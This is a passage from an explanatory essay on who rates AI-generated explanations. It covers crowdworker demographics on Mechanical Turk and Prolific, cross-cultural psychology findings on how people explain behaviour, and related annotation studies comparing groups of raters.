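| SNLI, test, new raters | 750 | 7 | 65 | 107.1 |

With five explanations per screen, the 14 SNLI raters cast 15,000 votes for training and tuning, or about 1,070 each. The 34 CommonsenseQA raters averaged about 437 votes each.

People shared the work unevenly, which the averages don't show. Half of the SNLI raters completed no more than about 128 screens each. Those seven did at most 900 of the 3,000 screens, so the other seven must have done at least 2,100, or 70%. On average, each of the busier seven judged at least 300 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. In the SNLI test data, five of the 11 raters did at least 79% of the work.

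Using a few busy raters has advantages, because they get practice, they apply the same standard from one day to the next, and a researcher can monitor them. Wiegreffe and colleagues say they made sure each experiment had a substantial number of different raters, to limit the influence of any one person. Fourteen may be enough for that purpose, and the check with seven new raters suggests it was. But fourteen is a very small number from which to learn what a population accepts, however many votes each person casts.

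It is also hard to say who the 14 SNLI raters were, because the researchers collected no personal information. In the survey by Difallah and colleagues, about 97% of workers in the five permitted countries lived in the US. If the raters had been drawn at random from such a pool, there would be roughly a two in three chance that all 14 lived there. This is only a rough guide, because the survey is older than the study and the raters were not drawn at random. But the raters from "Western, English-speaking countries" probably lived in the United States, with perhaps a handful elsewhere.

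### Who worked on Mechanical Turk

Difallah and colleagues estimated that Amazon's marketplace had between 100,000 and 200,000 workers, with about 2,450 available at any one moment, although Amazon used to advertise more than 500,000 in 190 countries. The platform filtered workers before researchers applied any filters of their own. Pew Research Center noted that the website was only in English, and Amazon restricted enrolment from abroad in 2012. Difallah and colleagues think that Amazon reversed this policy around May 2016, when the shares of Canadian and British workers jumped before gradually falling again.

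About 60% of the workers had been born after 1980, compared with 40% of American adults of working age. Women made up 55% of the American workers. The median household income of American workers was about $47,000, compared with $57,000 nationally, and 12.5% of their households earned more than $100,000, compared with 26.5% nationally. CloudResearch, a company that sells access to online participants, also found in its 2020 figures that workers were younger than the US population, but that their incomes were similar.

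Difallah and colleagues did not ask about education or politics, so their survey cannot show how much the workers differed from other Americans in either respect. Both could affect how workers judge explanations. People with degrees have had years of practice reading and writing the sort of prose teachers reward, and political views could affect whether someone accepts an explanation of, say, why people are poor.

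The platform behind these figures, Amazon Mechanical Turk, closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026), and Amazon's other data-labelling services can no longer use its workers. Nobody can repeat the GPT-3 study with the original rater pool. If researchers show the same explanations to people in Lagos and get different votes, the difference could come from the country, the new platform or the years in between.

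By the time Mechanical Turk closed, it was also unclear how much of the work was human. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) mentions a 2023 finding that up to 46% of workers used AI to complete their tasks. This is unlikely to affect the GPT-3 study, whose votes were collected before ChatGPT came out. Raters also have less reason to get help with ticking a box, which takes a few seconds, than with writing a paragraph. AI use is a more serious concern for votes collected since 2023. A rater who asks a chatbot whether an explanation is acceptable submits the chatbot's verdict as their own. If many raters consult the same few chatbots, a seemingly diverse pool could give rather uniform answers.

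### Prolific's country rule

The best-known alternative is Prolific, a British company that recruits people for research studies. Prolific's *Get high-quality, 100% human data in minutes* advertises more than 300,000 verified participants in over 38 countries. The company promises them at least $8 an hour and checks for bots, duplicate accounts and inattention. Researchers can filter participants by hundreds of attributes, including beliefs, but the page gives no breakdown of the pool by country, age, education or politics. Prolific offers representative samples for two countries, the US and the UK.

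Prolific accepts residents of most members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, but not of Turkey, Lithuania, Colombia or Costa Rica. It also accepts residents of Croatia. India, China and the whole of Africa are outside the OECD. Prolific explains in its *Participant FAQs* that it cannot confidently verify identity documents from some countries. Like the five-country rule in the GPT-3 study, this rule is meant to protect quality, here by keeping out fake accounts, but it also excludes most of the world's population.

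People who live elsewhere can at best join a waiting list. Prolific invites people from that list according to supply and demand within each demographic group and area of expertise, and it says some wait for months. This probably makes the pool slow to diversify, because the company has little reason to admit other people if most researchers ask for Americans and Britons.

Switching from Mechanical Turk to Prolific may bring in raters from a wider range of rich countries, but it excludes people such as workers in Delhi, who could join Mechanical Turk. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) recommends Prolific over Mechanical Turk as a way to increase cultural diversity, citing a 2017 comparison that found Prolific's participants more diverse and more honest.

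### Who takes part in studies of AI explanations

The GPT-3 study recruited its raters from a common source. Peters and Carman reviewed 206 papers, published between January 2012 and July 2022, in which researchers tested AI explanations on people. Each reviewer classified every paper independently, and they agreed well (kappa between 0.71 and 0.90). Sixty papers used Mechanical Turk and 19 used Prolific.

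Of the papers, 99 (48.1%) did not report which country or region their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 (81.3%) sampled only WEIRD countries, 11 had mixed samples and nine sampled only non-WEIRD countries. The US appeared in 53 papers, the UK in 13 and Germany in 12.

The 81.3% is a share of only the papers that reported a location, and the rest may differ. The share among all 206 papers would be 42% if none of the rest had sampled only WEIRD countries, and 90% if all of them had. The true figure is probably towards the upper end, since so many studies recruit on the same few platforms.

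Peters and Carman also examined how broadly researchers stated their conclusions. A narrow sample does no harm if researchers limit their conclusions to people like those they tested. But 75 of the 107 papers (70.1%) contained unrestricted conclusions, meaning claims about users, people or humans in general. Of those 75, 63 had sampled only WEIRD countries and 56 had sampled a single country or region. Papers with broad conclusions did not have significantly more diverse samples than papers with cautious ones.

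A paper counted as drawing a broad conclusion if it contained even one unqualified sentence, such as one saying "users prefer", even if it stated limits elsewhere. Many researchers write like this out of habit and would accept the qualification if asked. The GPT-3 study would probably count too, because its abstract refers to explanations "deemed acceptable by humans". But its ethics statement would put it in the small minority of papers whose researchers showed signs of considering whether culture might limit their results. Peters and Carman found no such sign in 193 of the 206 papers. They think culture might limit the results, partly because psychologists have found that people in some societies explain behaviour more by circumstances than by inner states.

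Earlier reviews of such studies had mostly overlooked the issue as well. Peters and Carman found 34 of these reviews, and 32 did not comment on the reliance on WEIRD participants. Twenty-eight made unrestricted claims of their own.

These numbers are only indirect evidence about acceptability models. Most of the 206 papers tested explanations of how a model reached a decision, such as which inputs mattered most, rather than free-text explanations of everyday facts. The participants' verdicts on those explanations were also not necessarily used to train a model. The review does show that researchers in this field usually recruit in the same few countries and seldom discuss it.

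A later survey, *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues, 2024), found much the same in research on explanations in recommender systems, the programs that suggest films, products or restaurants. It covered 124 papers from 2017 to 2022, which contained 158 user studies. Of these studies, 74 reported where the participants lived. Of the 7,646 people whose country could be identified, 3,381 (44%) were in the US, and Japan came second with 967. Very few participants were in Africa, Central and South America, Eastern Europe or South-East Asia.

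The survey also gives some of the details missing for Mechanical Turk. Most studies reported an average age between 20 and 40. About a third mentioned education, and 22 had recruited only students. In every study that gave a distribution of education levels, most participants held a bachelor's degree or were working towards one. Only three studies reported ethnicity. The typical rater was thus young and well educated, and often American.

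Both counts stop in 2022, and more recent complaints about participants have concerned their expertise. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, object that researchers too rarely test explanations on the people who will use them, such as doctors or teachers. They want studies to report how much participants know about the subject, AI and data analysis, but they do not list country. Expertise clearly matters, but a study could follow this advice in full and still test only American doctors.

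Even when researchers record their participants' demographics, they rarely analyse them. Wardatzky and colleagues found that 114 of the 158 studies recorded age, but only four analysed whether it affected how people responded to explanations. Fifty-one studies recorded education, and four analysed its effect. Of the 74 studies that recorded where participants lived, only one compared people from different countries.

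## Do people in different societies judge explanations differently?

Researchers who test AI explanations rarely compare countries, so most of the evidence on this question comes from psychologists, who have studied how people in different places explain each other's behaviour since the 1980s. Giving an explanation is a different task from rating someone else's. The explanations people give probably indicate something about which ones they would accept, but it isn't clear how much.

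### Personality in Chicago, circumstances in Mysore

In Joan Miller's classic 1984 study, Protestants in Chicago and Hindus in Mysore, southern India, described misconduct they had witnessed and said why they thought the person had done it. One Indian had paid a worker in advance for a job the worker never did, and blamed the worker's money troubles. An American who complained that a colleague had stolen ideas blamed the colleague's selfishness. Goethe-Institut's *The Fundamental Error of Lee Ross* gives the share of explanations that cited personality or context. The last column shows the remaining share.

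| Participants | Personality | Context | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| Indians | 15% | 32% | 53% |

Americans cited personality three times as often as Indians did, and Indians cited context about twice as often as Americans did. Textbooks can make these large differences look even larger. According to its caption, a textbook chart of Miller's data, Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*, divides the personality explanations by the total of personality and context explanations. This leaves out all other explanations, which made up about half of those the Indians gave. On the figures above, the method gives 75% for the Americans and 32% for the Indians, a gap of 43 points instead of 30.

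The habit of citing personality appears to be learned. American children aged 8 to 11 cited it in 13% of their explanations, and 15-year-olds in 30%. The gap between the two countries was wider among adults than among children.

A later study, *Culture moderates the self-serving bias*, found a similar pattern among students. When 195 undergraduates in India and 162 in Canada explained good and bad life events, the Indians gave more contextual causes. The Indians also had a stronger self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for successes and blame failures on something else, so the difference between the groups was not simply that Indians looked more to outside causes.

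*Culture and Cause* (Morris and Peng, 1994) compared Americans and Chinese in three ways. American and Chinese students differed in how they saw the causes of social events. English-language newspapers explained crimes more by the criminal's character, while Chinese-language newspapers explained the same crimes more by the situation. In a survey, Chinese and American respondents gave different weight to character and circumstances as causes of recent murders, and differed about whether the murders would still have happened in other circumstances. The newspaper articles are useful evidence because reporters didn't write them for a study, although they partly reflect the conventions of journalism.

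*Culture and Systems of Thought* (Nisbett, Peng and colleagues, 2001) describes research that used cartoons of fish moving in relation to one another as social events. Chinese participants were more likely than Americans to think that something outside an individual fish, rather than inside it, caused its movement. The cartoons have an advantage over murders and workplace quarrels as test cases because everyone sees the same event and few people have strong opinions about it beforehand.

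The evidence on physical events is mixed. Morris and Peng found no difference between their American and Chinese students. In later experiments that Nisbett and colleagues review, Chinese participants referred more to the surroundings when explaining ambiguous events that seemed to involve water, air or magnetism, for instance by comparing a floating ball with the water around it. When the event involved a lever or a collision like that between billiard balls, the two groups gave almost identical explanations. If ratings follow the same pattern, people everywhere should mostly agree about explanations of simple mechanical facts.

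The pattern isn't a simple split between the West and the rest of the world, either. When 251 students at the University of Malawi and 331 at the University of Newcastle in Australia gave their views on the causes of Third World poverty, the Malawians were more inclined to blame the poor, and the Australians to blame circumstances such as nature, governments and international exploitation. A simple contrast between individualist and collectivist societies would predict the opposite, since Malawi is neither Western nor rich.

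### Adding context without giving up on character

Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan (1999) conclude from a review of the evidence that people across cultures, including East Asians, commonly explain behaviour by character. The difference comes mainly from a stronger belief in East Asia that context matters too. *Culture and Causal Cognition* similarly reports that East Asians tend to explain behaviour by the interaction of a person's character with the situation, whereas Americans often attribute it directly to character. A rater in Seoul might therefore explain a theft by poverty and still be satisfied with an explanation that mentions greed.

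The difference between societies can be small. In one experiment, Americans and Koreans read an essay for or against capital punishment and guessed what its writer really believed, knowing that the writer had not been free to choose a side. According to a Carleton College teaching page, Americans gave writers of essays for capital punishment an average attitude score of 60.0 and writers of essays against it 23.0, a gap of 37 points. Koreans gave them 55.4 and 26.2, a gap of 29 points. Both groups therefore took a compulsory essay as a sign of real belief.

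Choi and Nisbett then had participants write an essay themselves, with no choice of side, before judging someone else's. Nisbett and colleagues report that the Koreans' inferences became much less extreme after this, while the Americans' stayed as strong as before.

This matters for acceptability judgements because people can give different explanations while accepting the same ones. Suppose that nine out of ten people in both Chicago and Mysore would accept both "he was selfish" and "he was short of money". Miller asked people only for their own explanations, so she could still have found her 30-point gap if different explanations came to mind first in the two cities.

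### From explaining people to explaining machines

Peters and Carman, whose review found that most studies of AI explanations with a known location had sampled only WEIRD countries, also argue that the explanations themselves suit Western users better. Their argument has three steps, one of them largely implicit, and a conclusion:

1. People in many non-Western societies explain behaviour more by roles, norms and circumstances than by inner states.
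2. Most explanations that AI systems give to ordinary users cite factors inside the system, often in mental language such as "thinks" or "knows".
3. People want a machine's decisions explained in the way they explain a person's.
4. So many users in those societies may find the explanations unsatisfying and trust them less.

Peters and Carman illustrate the contrast with a nurse who helps a patient and a man who robs a bank. An observer who looks for external causes might say that caring for patients is the nurse's job and that the man was poor, without mentioning what either of them wanted. Peters and Carman cite an estimate that 70% of the world's population lives in collectivist cultures, where people tend to see the self as bound up with others, so their argument, if sound, applies to a great many users.

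The argument is a good reply to designers who defend explanations in terms of a machine's "beliefs" and "desires" by saying that users expect them, because people explain one another that way. If Miller's findings hold up, that defence doesn't apply to all users. But predicting what users will expect requires separate evidence that they carry their habits of explaining people over to machines. Someone who explains a neighbour's conduct by social duty may not expect a spam filter's behaviour to be explained that way.

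The word "internal" also has two meanings. When a bank's system explains that low income counted most against a loan application, the explanation is internal in Peters and Carman's sense because it cites a factor in the system's own calculation. For the applicant, though, low income is a circumstance. Miller's participants chose between explanations based on a person's character and explanations based on that person's situation, and it is hard to say which of these the bank's explanation resembles.

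Peters and Carman took four explanations from published studies and reworded them to cite a task, a rule or other people. In paraphrase, the pairs are:

| Published explanation | Reworded explanation |
|---|---|
| The system is confident in its answer because of similar past cases. | The answer will be correct because the system's task is to find the likeliest result from those cases. |
| A decision tree shows why the classifier thinks so. | The classifier gave this output because its rules prescribe it for such an input. |
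| A learning app thinks an exercise matches the student's level. | The exercise matched this level for most users who had reached it. |
| A program knows what something is because it realises certain facts. | The program classifies it that way because its task is to do so when given those facts. |

They say they know of no experiment testing whether people from individualist and collectivist cultures react differently to such pairs. They think different reactions are likely and ask other researchers to run the experiment.

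Results from these exact pairs would be hard to interpret because some of the rewordings change the information as well as the style. The new version for the learning app adds evidence about other users, and the one for the confident prediction leaves out the confidence. A classifier's rules are also part of it, just as its decision tree is. A fairer test would keep the facts the same and change only whether the text presents them as the machine's thoughts.

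The argument applies even less directly to the explanations in the GPT-3 study, which were reasons why an answer is right, not accounts of GPT-3's inner workings. Differences between societies could still affect how people rate these explanations, but only through their content, such as whether the stated cause is greed or scarcity.

### When students rated causes of a crash and a war

Klein, Rasmussen, Lin, Hoffman and Case (2014) studied a task closer to the rater's. Their paper, *Influencing Preferences for Different Types of Causal Explanation of Complex Events*, reports three experiments in which college students assessed explanations of the American economic collapse of 2007–08 and the sudden success of the US military in Iraq in 2007. Some explanations gave a single cause, and more complex ones gave several causes or showed how they were connected. The researchers also varied the audience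 or purpose for which students assessed the explanations.

Malaysian students of Chinese ethnicity preferred complex explanations more than American students did. This is a ranking difference: the two groups disagree about which explanation is better. In a threshold difference, the groups rank explanations alike, but one accepts them more readily. A filter that chooses among candidate explanations is much more vulnerable to a ranking difference, because it may return the wrong explanation for one of the groups.

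However, the difference between Americans and Malaysians depended on whether the students could compare simple and complex explanations. When they could, they generally preferred the complex ones. When they couldn't, the preference for simple explanations grew and the difference between the two groups disappeared. Peters and Carman cite the experiments as evidence that East Asians prefer more detailed explanations, but do not mention that the difference disappeared when students couldn't compare.

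That detail matters for acceptability models because raters in the GPT-3 study could compare five explanations on one screen, while a user of the finished system would see only the one the filter chose. If Klein and colleagues' result carries over, national differences would appear when raters compare explanations but fade when users read a single one. A Malaysian rater pool might then produce a different filter, even though Malaysian and American users would be equally content with either filter's choices.

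One set of experiments with students is limited evidence for this conclusion. Both events were American, and the American students had probably heard more about them. They may have preferred simple explanations partly because they could fill in the missing details, as with Black Friday. An experiment that added a Malaysian event could separate the effect of familiarity from a general preference for complexity.

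Some Korean evidence is consistent with the Malaysian preference. In an experiment described by Nisbett and colleagues, European American, Asian American and Korean participants read a detective story with a long list of facts and marked those irrelevant to solving the mystery. Koreans marked far fewer facts as irrelevant than European Americans, and Asian Americans were in between. Raters in the GPT-3 study had a similar task when they decided whether new information in an explanation was relevant to the answer. A rater who thinks most facts could matter might accept a rambling explanation that another rater would reject.

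Surprise may also affect how people judge explanations. In another experiment from the same review, participants read about a kind and religious student who was late to give a sermon and passed a man asking for help. Koreans and Americans who did not know the outcome both put the chance that the student would help at about 80%. Other participants learned that he had not helped, then said what they would have predicted. The Americans still said about 80% and were very surprised, while the Koreans said about 50% and were not.

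Acceptability raters always know the answer before they judge the explanation. If an answer immediately seems natural to people, they may accept weaker explanations for it, and so say yes more often. That would be a threshold difference, but this is only a guess, since the experiment measured surprise, not satisfaction with an explanation.

### Are rocks pointy for a reason?

Psychologists have also studied whether people accept explanations that give natural things a purpose. *Religion and Morality* describes research in which children chose between explanations of why rocks are pointy. They tended to reject erosion by wind and rain and prefer the explanation that the points stop elephants from sitting on the rocks. Here the children were judging explanations that others wrote, as acceptability raters do.

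Research with Romani adults who had never been to school suggests that this preference can persist into adulthood. The Romani are a minority who live mainly in Europe, so this is a poor example of a difference between the West and elsewhere. Lack of schooling seems the more obvious cause, because these adults did not know the scientific explanations that compete with purpose-based ones. A rater pool could include every country and still leave out people like them, because crowdworkers who can read long instructions in English have nearly all been to school, wherever they live.

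Differences between societies would affect only a few acceptability questions. Most people anywhere would probably accept the explanation that birds have wings so that they can fly, and few commonsense questions are about the origin of rocks.

### Experiments with machines that explain themselves

Researchers can directly measure how people think about causes, without using nationality as a stand-in. Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024) did this with a British sample of 468 people in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations*. Participants read about 28 actions by a household robot, each with one explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how useful the explanation was for understanding the action. Each explanation cited the robot's belief, its goal or both, or merely restated the action. Participants also answered questions about whether they attribute events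 to individuals or to the interaction between individuals and their situation, which is the contrast behind the cultural argument.

Explanations that gave both a belief and a goal were the most useful overall. People's views of causality were associated with how they rated some types of explanation, but the direction is hard to predict from theory. Kopecka and colleagues had earlier found evidence that people who attended more to context preferred goals, while more analytic thinkers preferred beliefs. One might have expected the opposite, because a robot's beliefs describe its surroundings. Designers who relied on the theory to choose explanations for an East Asian audience might therefore have chosen the wrong kind.

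One example from Kopecka and colleagues is also hard to classify as an internal or external cause. A robot prepared a meal, and the explanation was that it was close to a usual mealtime. They count this as citing a belief, since the robot acted on its information about the time, but a reader would more likely take it as a fact about the situation. Many explanations can be phrased as either a belief or a fact, and if people mainly care about the fact, the difference in style may matter little.

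In *The Influence of Content and Explainability on the Perception of the AI Chatbot "ExplainitAI"*, Said, Kang and Potinteu (2025) compared responses from 297 people in Germany and South Korea. They set quotas for the make-up of each sample, which is better than recruiting whichever students are available. Participants used a chatbot based on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The researchers varied the topic and one aspect of explanation, the contextual information provided.

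Koreans trusted the chatbot more, reported better experiences with it and were more inclined to see AI as an opportunity. People trusted it less on socially contested topics such as migration than on health or entertainment. These results describe attitudes to AI and don't show whether Koreans thought the explanations were better. Someone who likes chatbots may rate a chatbot's explanations more highly without reading them carefully.

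The more relevant result is that the effects of country, topic and explanation condition depended on one another. This suggests that the same contextual information may not work equally well for Germans and Koreans on every topic. But 297 people is a small sample for separating three influences, and trust is different from acceptance. Said and colleagues give a reason to test explanations in both countries, but they don't estimate how far German and Korean raters would disagree about them.

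### Little variation in *Many Labs 2*

The best general evidence that people are alike comes from *Many Labs 2*, which repeated 28 published psychology experiments with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories. It used 125 samples and ran each experiment on about half of them. It was much larger than any of the comparisons above, and the researchers fixed their methods in advance.

Results varied little between samples and depended more on the experiment than on where researchers ran it. The variation between samples was statistically significant for 11 of the 28 effects, but mostly slight. Tau, the standard deviation of the true effect across samples, was above 0.20 for only one effect. An exploratory comparison of WEIRD and less WEIRD cultures also found little difference.

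This doesn't prove that raters everywhere agree, partly because only 15 of the 28 effects replicated by the usual standard of statistical significance. An effect that exists nowhere can't differ between countries, and most of the significant variation was in effects that were large overall. Counting all 28 therefore makes people look more uniform than counting only the real effects would.

The other reason is that an effect is a difference between conditions, so it can be the same in two countries whose raters differ in how readily they accept explanations. Suppose raters in one country accept 70% of grammatical explanations and 60% of ungrammatical ones, while raters in another accept 50% and 40%. Grammar raises acceptance by ten points in both countries, so a study of the grammar effect would find no variation, even though the first country's raters accept explanations much more often.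 *Many Labs 2* therefore provides little evidence against threshold differences. It is stronger evidence against ranking differences, because a difference in what people prefer would change the effect.

*Many Labs 2* also gives a reason to be careful about the older cultural studies. The median effect was 0.60 standard deviations in the original experiments and 0.15 in the replications. Even if Miller's gap is real, it may be smaller than 30 points in a new, larger sample. However, psychologists have found similar differences with stories, cartoons and newspapers, so they are unlikely to all be flukes.

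### Students and nations

Many of the participants in these comparisons were students, who are unrepresentative of any country's population. Students in Malaysia and the United States may have more in common with each other than with farmers or shopkeepers at home. If so, the comparisons understate the difference between the two populations. The comparisons could also overstate it if one university is more selective than the other or teaches different subjects. Klein and colleagues' Malaysian participants also belonged to an ethnic minority, so their preferences are weak evidence about Malaysians in general.

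Countries are a rough measure of culture. Peters and Carman acknowledge that people within a country usually vary widely, and that labels such as "individualist" and "collectivist" risk stereotyping them. They suggest researchers might drop the labels and ask more directly which users are satisfied with which explanations. *Current Perspectives on Cognitive Diversity* describes a comparison of three groups of children in one country: Menominee children on a Native American reservation, rural children of European descent and urban children of European descent. The urban children differed from both other groups, so growing up in a city mattered in a way that neither nationality nor ancestry would reveal.

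"Western" is also a broad label. Nisbett and colleagues note that most of the people of European culture in this research were Americans, who may differ more from East Asians than Europeans or Latin Americans do. If so, a filter trained mostly on Americans' votes might suit people in Spain less well than the label "Western" implies.

Differences between populations may still be large, but a researcher who compares the average American with the average Indian could miss the ones that matter to users.

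### How much of this applies to a quiz answer

Many acceptability questions are not about people's conduct. A preference for explanations based on character or circumstances seems unlikely to affect how someone judges "an auditorium is a place on a university campus", for example. The evidence from levers and billiard balls also suggests that people in different societies explain plain physical facts in much the same way.

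The research is more relevant to the commonsense questions that concern behaviour. *A cross-cultural investigation of people's intuitive beliefs about the origins of cognition* cites findings that American parents were more likely than Japanese and Chinese parents to attribute a child's success at school to innate ability instead of effort. Japanese raters might therefore be less likely than American raters to favour an explanation that a student passed an exam because of natural talent. The same article mentions that adults in the United States and India both preferred nurture to nature as the source of human knowledge, so a difference between societies isn't guaranteed even here.

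The Black Friday explanation shows why the direction is hard to predict. It attributes the fights to circumstances, such as sales and scarce goods, without mentioning greedy or aggressive shoppers. If Miller's pattern extends to ratings, readers in Mysore should find it more satisfying than readers in Chicago. But readers in Mysore are also less likely to know about Black Friday, which should make it less satisfying. The two effects could cancel out, and a study that reported only average ratings would then miss that raters in the two cities had judged the explanation quite differently.

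There is strong evidence that societies differ in how people explain behaviour, at least for Americans compared with Indians and East Asians. The evidence that they differ in which explanations people prefer is much weaker. It comes mainly from the Malaysian and American students, whose disagreement vanished when they could not compare explanations, and from indirect sources such as the detective story. These findings apply only by analogy to yes-or-no votes on free-text explanations of quiz answers. The analogy is reasonable for questions about why people do things but poor for questions about where to find an auditorium. The evidence supports Wiegreffe and colleagues' statement that such judgements "may" vary significantly between populations, but not a stronger claim.

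## What related rating tasks show about group differences

Researchers have rarely asked two populations to judge the same free-text explanations, but they have compared groups on several similar tasks. These include labelling the kind of answers that explanations are written to support, choosing between AI responses, rating emails and deciding how far to trust a chatbot. Each task only partly resembles judging whether an explanation is acceptable, so the results only partly apply to such judgements.

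### Disagreement about the answer

An explanation supports an answer, and people in different countries may disagree about the answer. Huang and Yang (2023), in *Culturally Aware Natural Language Inference*, studied this with sentence pairs like those in SNLI, one of the two datasets in the GPT-3 study. They asked 125 workers in the United States and 35 in India, recruited on Mechanical Turk, to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. They then converted the ratings into the three SNLI labels and took the majority label in each country.

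American and Indian annotators labelled about 2,700 pairs, and the 30% on which neither group largely agreed were dropped. On about 30% of the remaining pairs, the American and Indian majorities chose different labels.

Huang and Yang mostly looked for customs that differ between the two countries, such as tipping, bargaining and weddings, so this figure doesn't apply to ordinary sentence pairs. Chance also explains some of the differences. Workers within each country often disagreed (kappa between 0.29 and 0.58, depending on the label and country), so two groups of Americans would sometimes reach different majorities too, though Huang and Yang don't report how often. They also tested 50 sentences that were ambiguous for reasons unrelated to culture, and the two countries' labels differed on only 10% of them. Customs therefore probably account for a good part of the 30%.

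One of the sentence pairs comes from SNLI. In the first sentence, a boy hits a ball with a bat while others watch, and in the second, he is playing in a baseball game. Its gold label is "true". In India the most common bat-and-ball game is cricket, and the two groups labelled the pair differently.

A rater in Mumbai might have to judge an explanation of that gold label, such as that baseball players hit balls with bats and often have spectators. If the rater follows the GPT-3 study's instruction to accept the gold label, they may well tick the box, and their vote will look the same as an American's even though they would have given a different answer. A rater who can't set aside their doubt about the label will leave the box empty, and the researchers will record an objection to the explanation when the rater was objecting to the answer.

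Raters have to accept the judgement of whoever set the gold label. Recruiting them from fifty countries would not change this, because they would all be judging reasons for the same answers. Comparing acceptability votes between countries could therefore understate how much users would disagree, since users of a real system have not agreed to accept its answers.

When two groups disagree about labels, a trained model does not necessarily perform worse for one of them. Huang and Yang tested five models that other researchers had trained on existing inference datasets, and each matched the American and Indian labels about equally well. GPT-4 did slightly better on the American labels, scoring 0.80 against 0.75 on the Indian ones, where 1 is perfect.

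### Choosing between AI responses

People's choices between AI responses are closer to acceptability votes, because the rater judges text written for a reader. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared such choices in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each country. Participants saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom", and picked the best of four short responses to each. They read these in their country's main language or, in India, in Hindi or English.

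One of the four responses was the default from Llama 3.3, a language model made by Meta. The researchers selected the other three to express different values. For most prompts, two of these three leaned in opposite directions, either between tradition and secular reason or between security and self-expression, and the third was balanced.

The values people preferred varied widely within each country but differed little between the five countries. The similarity between countries is surprising because political scientists derived these two contrasts from differences between societies in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the countries looked alike because the prompts were about everyday matters, whereas the World Values Survey asks about subjects such as God, abortion and national pride.

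The result also depends on which choices the analysis counted. The main comparison excludes a considerable difference between countries because it leaves out every case in which a participant picked Llama's default response. Americans did this 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The reason for this difference is unclear. The default responses tended to express secular and self-expression values, but people may also have responded to their style, and translation from English may have made them less appealing outside the United States.

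Leaving out these choices also makes the variation within countries harder to interpret. The average American had only about three choices left for each of the two contrasts, so some of the spread in individual scores must be due to chance. The similarity of the national averages is more reliable because each comes from thousands of people.

Groups can also appear to agree because the responses they see are too similar. When Zhang and colleagues had language models write four responses to a prompt independently, only 15% of the sets, on average, contained at least one traditional response. When they instead asked for four responses representing diverse values, 60% did. Similarly, if researchers showed the GPT-3 explanations to people in two countries and found no difference in their judgements, one reason might be that GPT-3 had imitated the style of the same few researchers every time.

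Zhang and colleagues used the more varied method to build *Community Alignment*, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons made in 2025. Its 3,603 annotators lived in the same five countries but did not take part in the survey. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare groups on identical items. For 44% of the comparisons, annotators also explained their choice in their own words.

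The company that supplied the annotators checked that they knew some English. The instructions were in English, and annotators had to write their explanations in English so that staff could check them. Among the Indian annotators, 82% had completed at least post-secondary education, 69% were men and 74% were under 35. Zhang and colleagues built a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education. They warn that the preferences they collected may not represent places where people speak no English.

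An earlier dataset, PRISM, was less suited to comparing groups. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues released it in 2024 with 27,172 comparisons from 1,500 people, and 99% of the comparisons are in English. Each prompt had one annotator, so no two people judged the same responses. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding from PRISM that race and region help predict what people discuss with language models. So if Nigerians and Britons in such a dataset prefer different responses, they may have different tastes or may have asked different questions.

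The survey is the best evidence here that people in different countries can have similar preferences about everyday text. However, because participants had to choose a favourite, it can show whether groups rank texts differently but not whether their thresholds differ.

### Rating emails within one country

Groups within a country can also differ. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) presents the POPQUORN dataset, produced by 1,484 Americans recruited through Prolific, a sample that matched the US population by sex, age and race. Different participants rated how offensive online comments were, answered questions about a passage, rewrote emails to make them more polite, and rated the politeness of the original and rewritten emails.

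The email ratings are the most relevant because explanations, like the emails, differ in style while saying much the same thing. The table compares the effect of the rewriting with differences between groups of raters. All figures are points on a 1-to-5 scale, and the group differences come from a regression that controls for the email being rated.

| Comparison | Difference in politeness rating |
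|---|---|
| Rewritten emails against originals | +0.8 |
| Raters aged 50–54 against those aged 18–25 | +0.31 |
| Black raters against Asian raters | +0.19 |
| White raters against Asian raters | +0.06 |
| Raters with a college degree against those who finished high school | −0.15 |
| Women against men | −0.04 |

Most of the group differences are statistically clear, but the email's content affected ratings far more than the rater's group did. Raters also disagreed a lot (Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.43) for reasons that these categories don't capture.

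The education result matters because, as earlier sections described, participants in studies of AI explanations tend to be well educated. If graduates were also stricter about explanations, a pool full of graduates would accept fewer explanations than the public would, which would be a threshold difference. The regression can't detect a ranking difference, because it estimates only how much higher or lower each group's ratings are overall.

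The offensiveness ratings weakly suggest that racial groups rank comments differently. Pei and Jurgens compared each group's average ratings with the same comments' scores in an older dataset. The correlation was 0.66 for White raters but only about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. They infer that mostly White annotators produced the old scores. However, a sample that matches the US population has far fewer Black and Asian members than White ones, and averages from fewer people are noisier, which lowers a correlation even if the groups have the same opinions.

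Groups differed even on the question-answering task, which has right answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, people with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than people with high school diplomas, and scores also differed by race and age. Pei and Jurgens note that these differences resemble known inequalities in American education, but their data can't show the cause. If an acceptability vote is taken to measure an explanation's quality, such differences would be a reason to test raters' comprehension.

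The dataset's gold answers were sometimes wrong too. Pei and Jurgens checked 50 cases in which the crowd's answer didn't fully match the gold answer, and the crowd was right in eight of them.

All these raters lived in the United States, and ideas of good writing may differ more between countries. *Culture is Everywhere*, a position paper by Oh and colleagues, gives the example of Korean emails to superiors, which often begin with a remark about the season or the weather. It also cites work suggesting that Western readers prefer concise, linear writing more strongly than some East Asian readers do. If that is true of explanations, raters in Seoul and Chicago could prefer different explanations even if they agree on the facts, though the paper does not test this.

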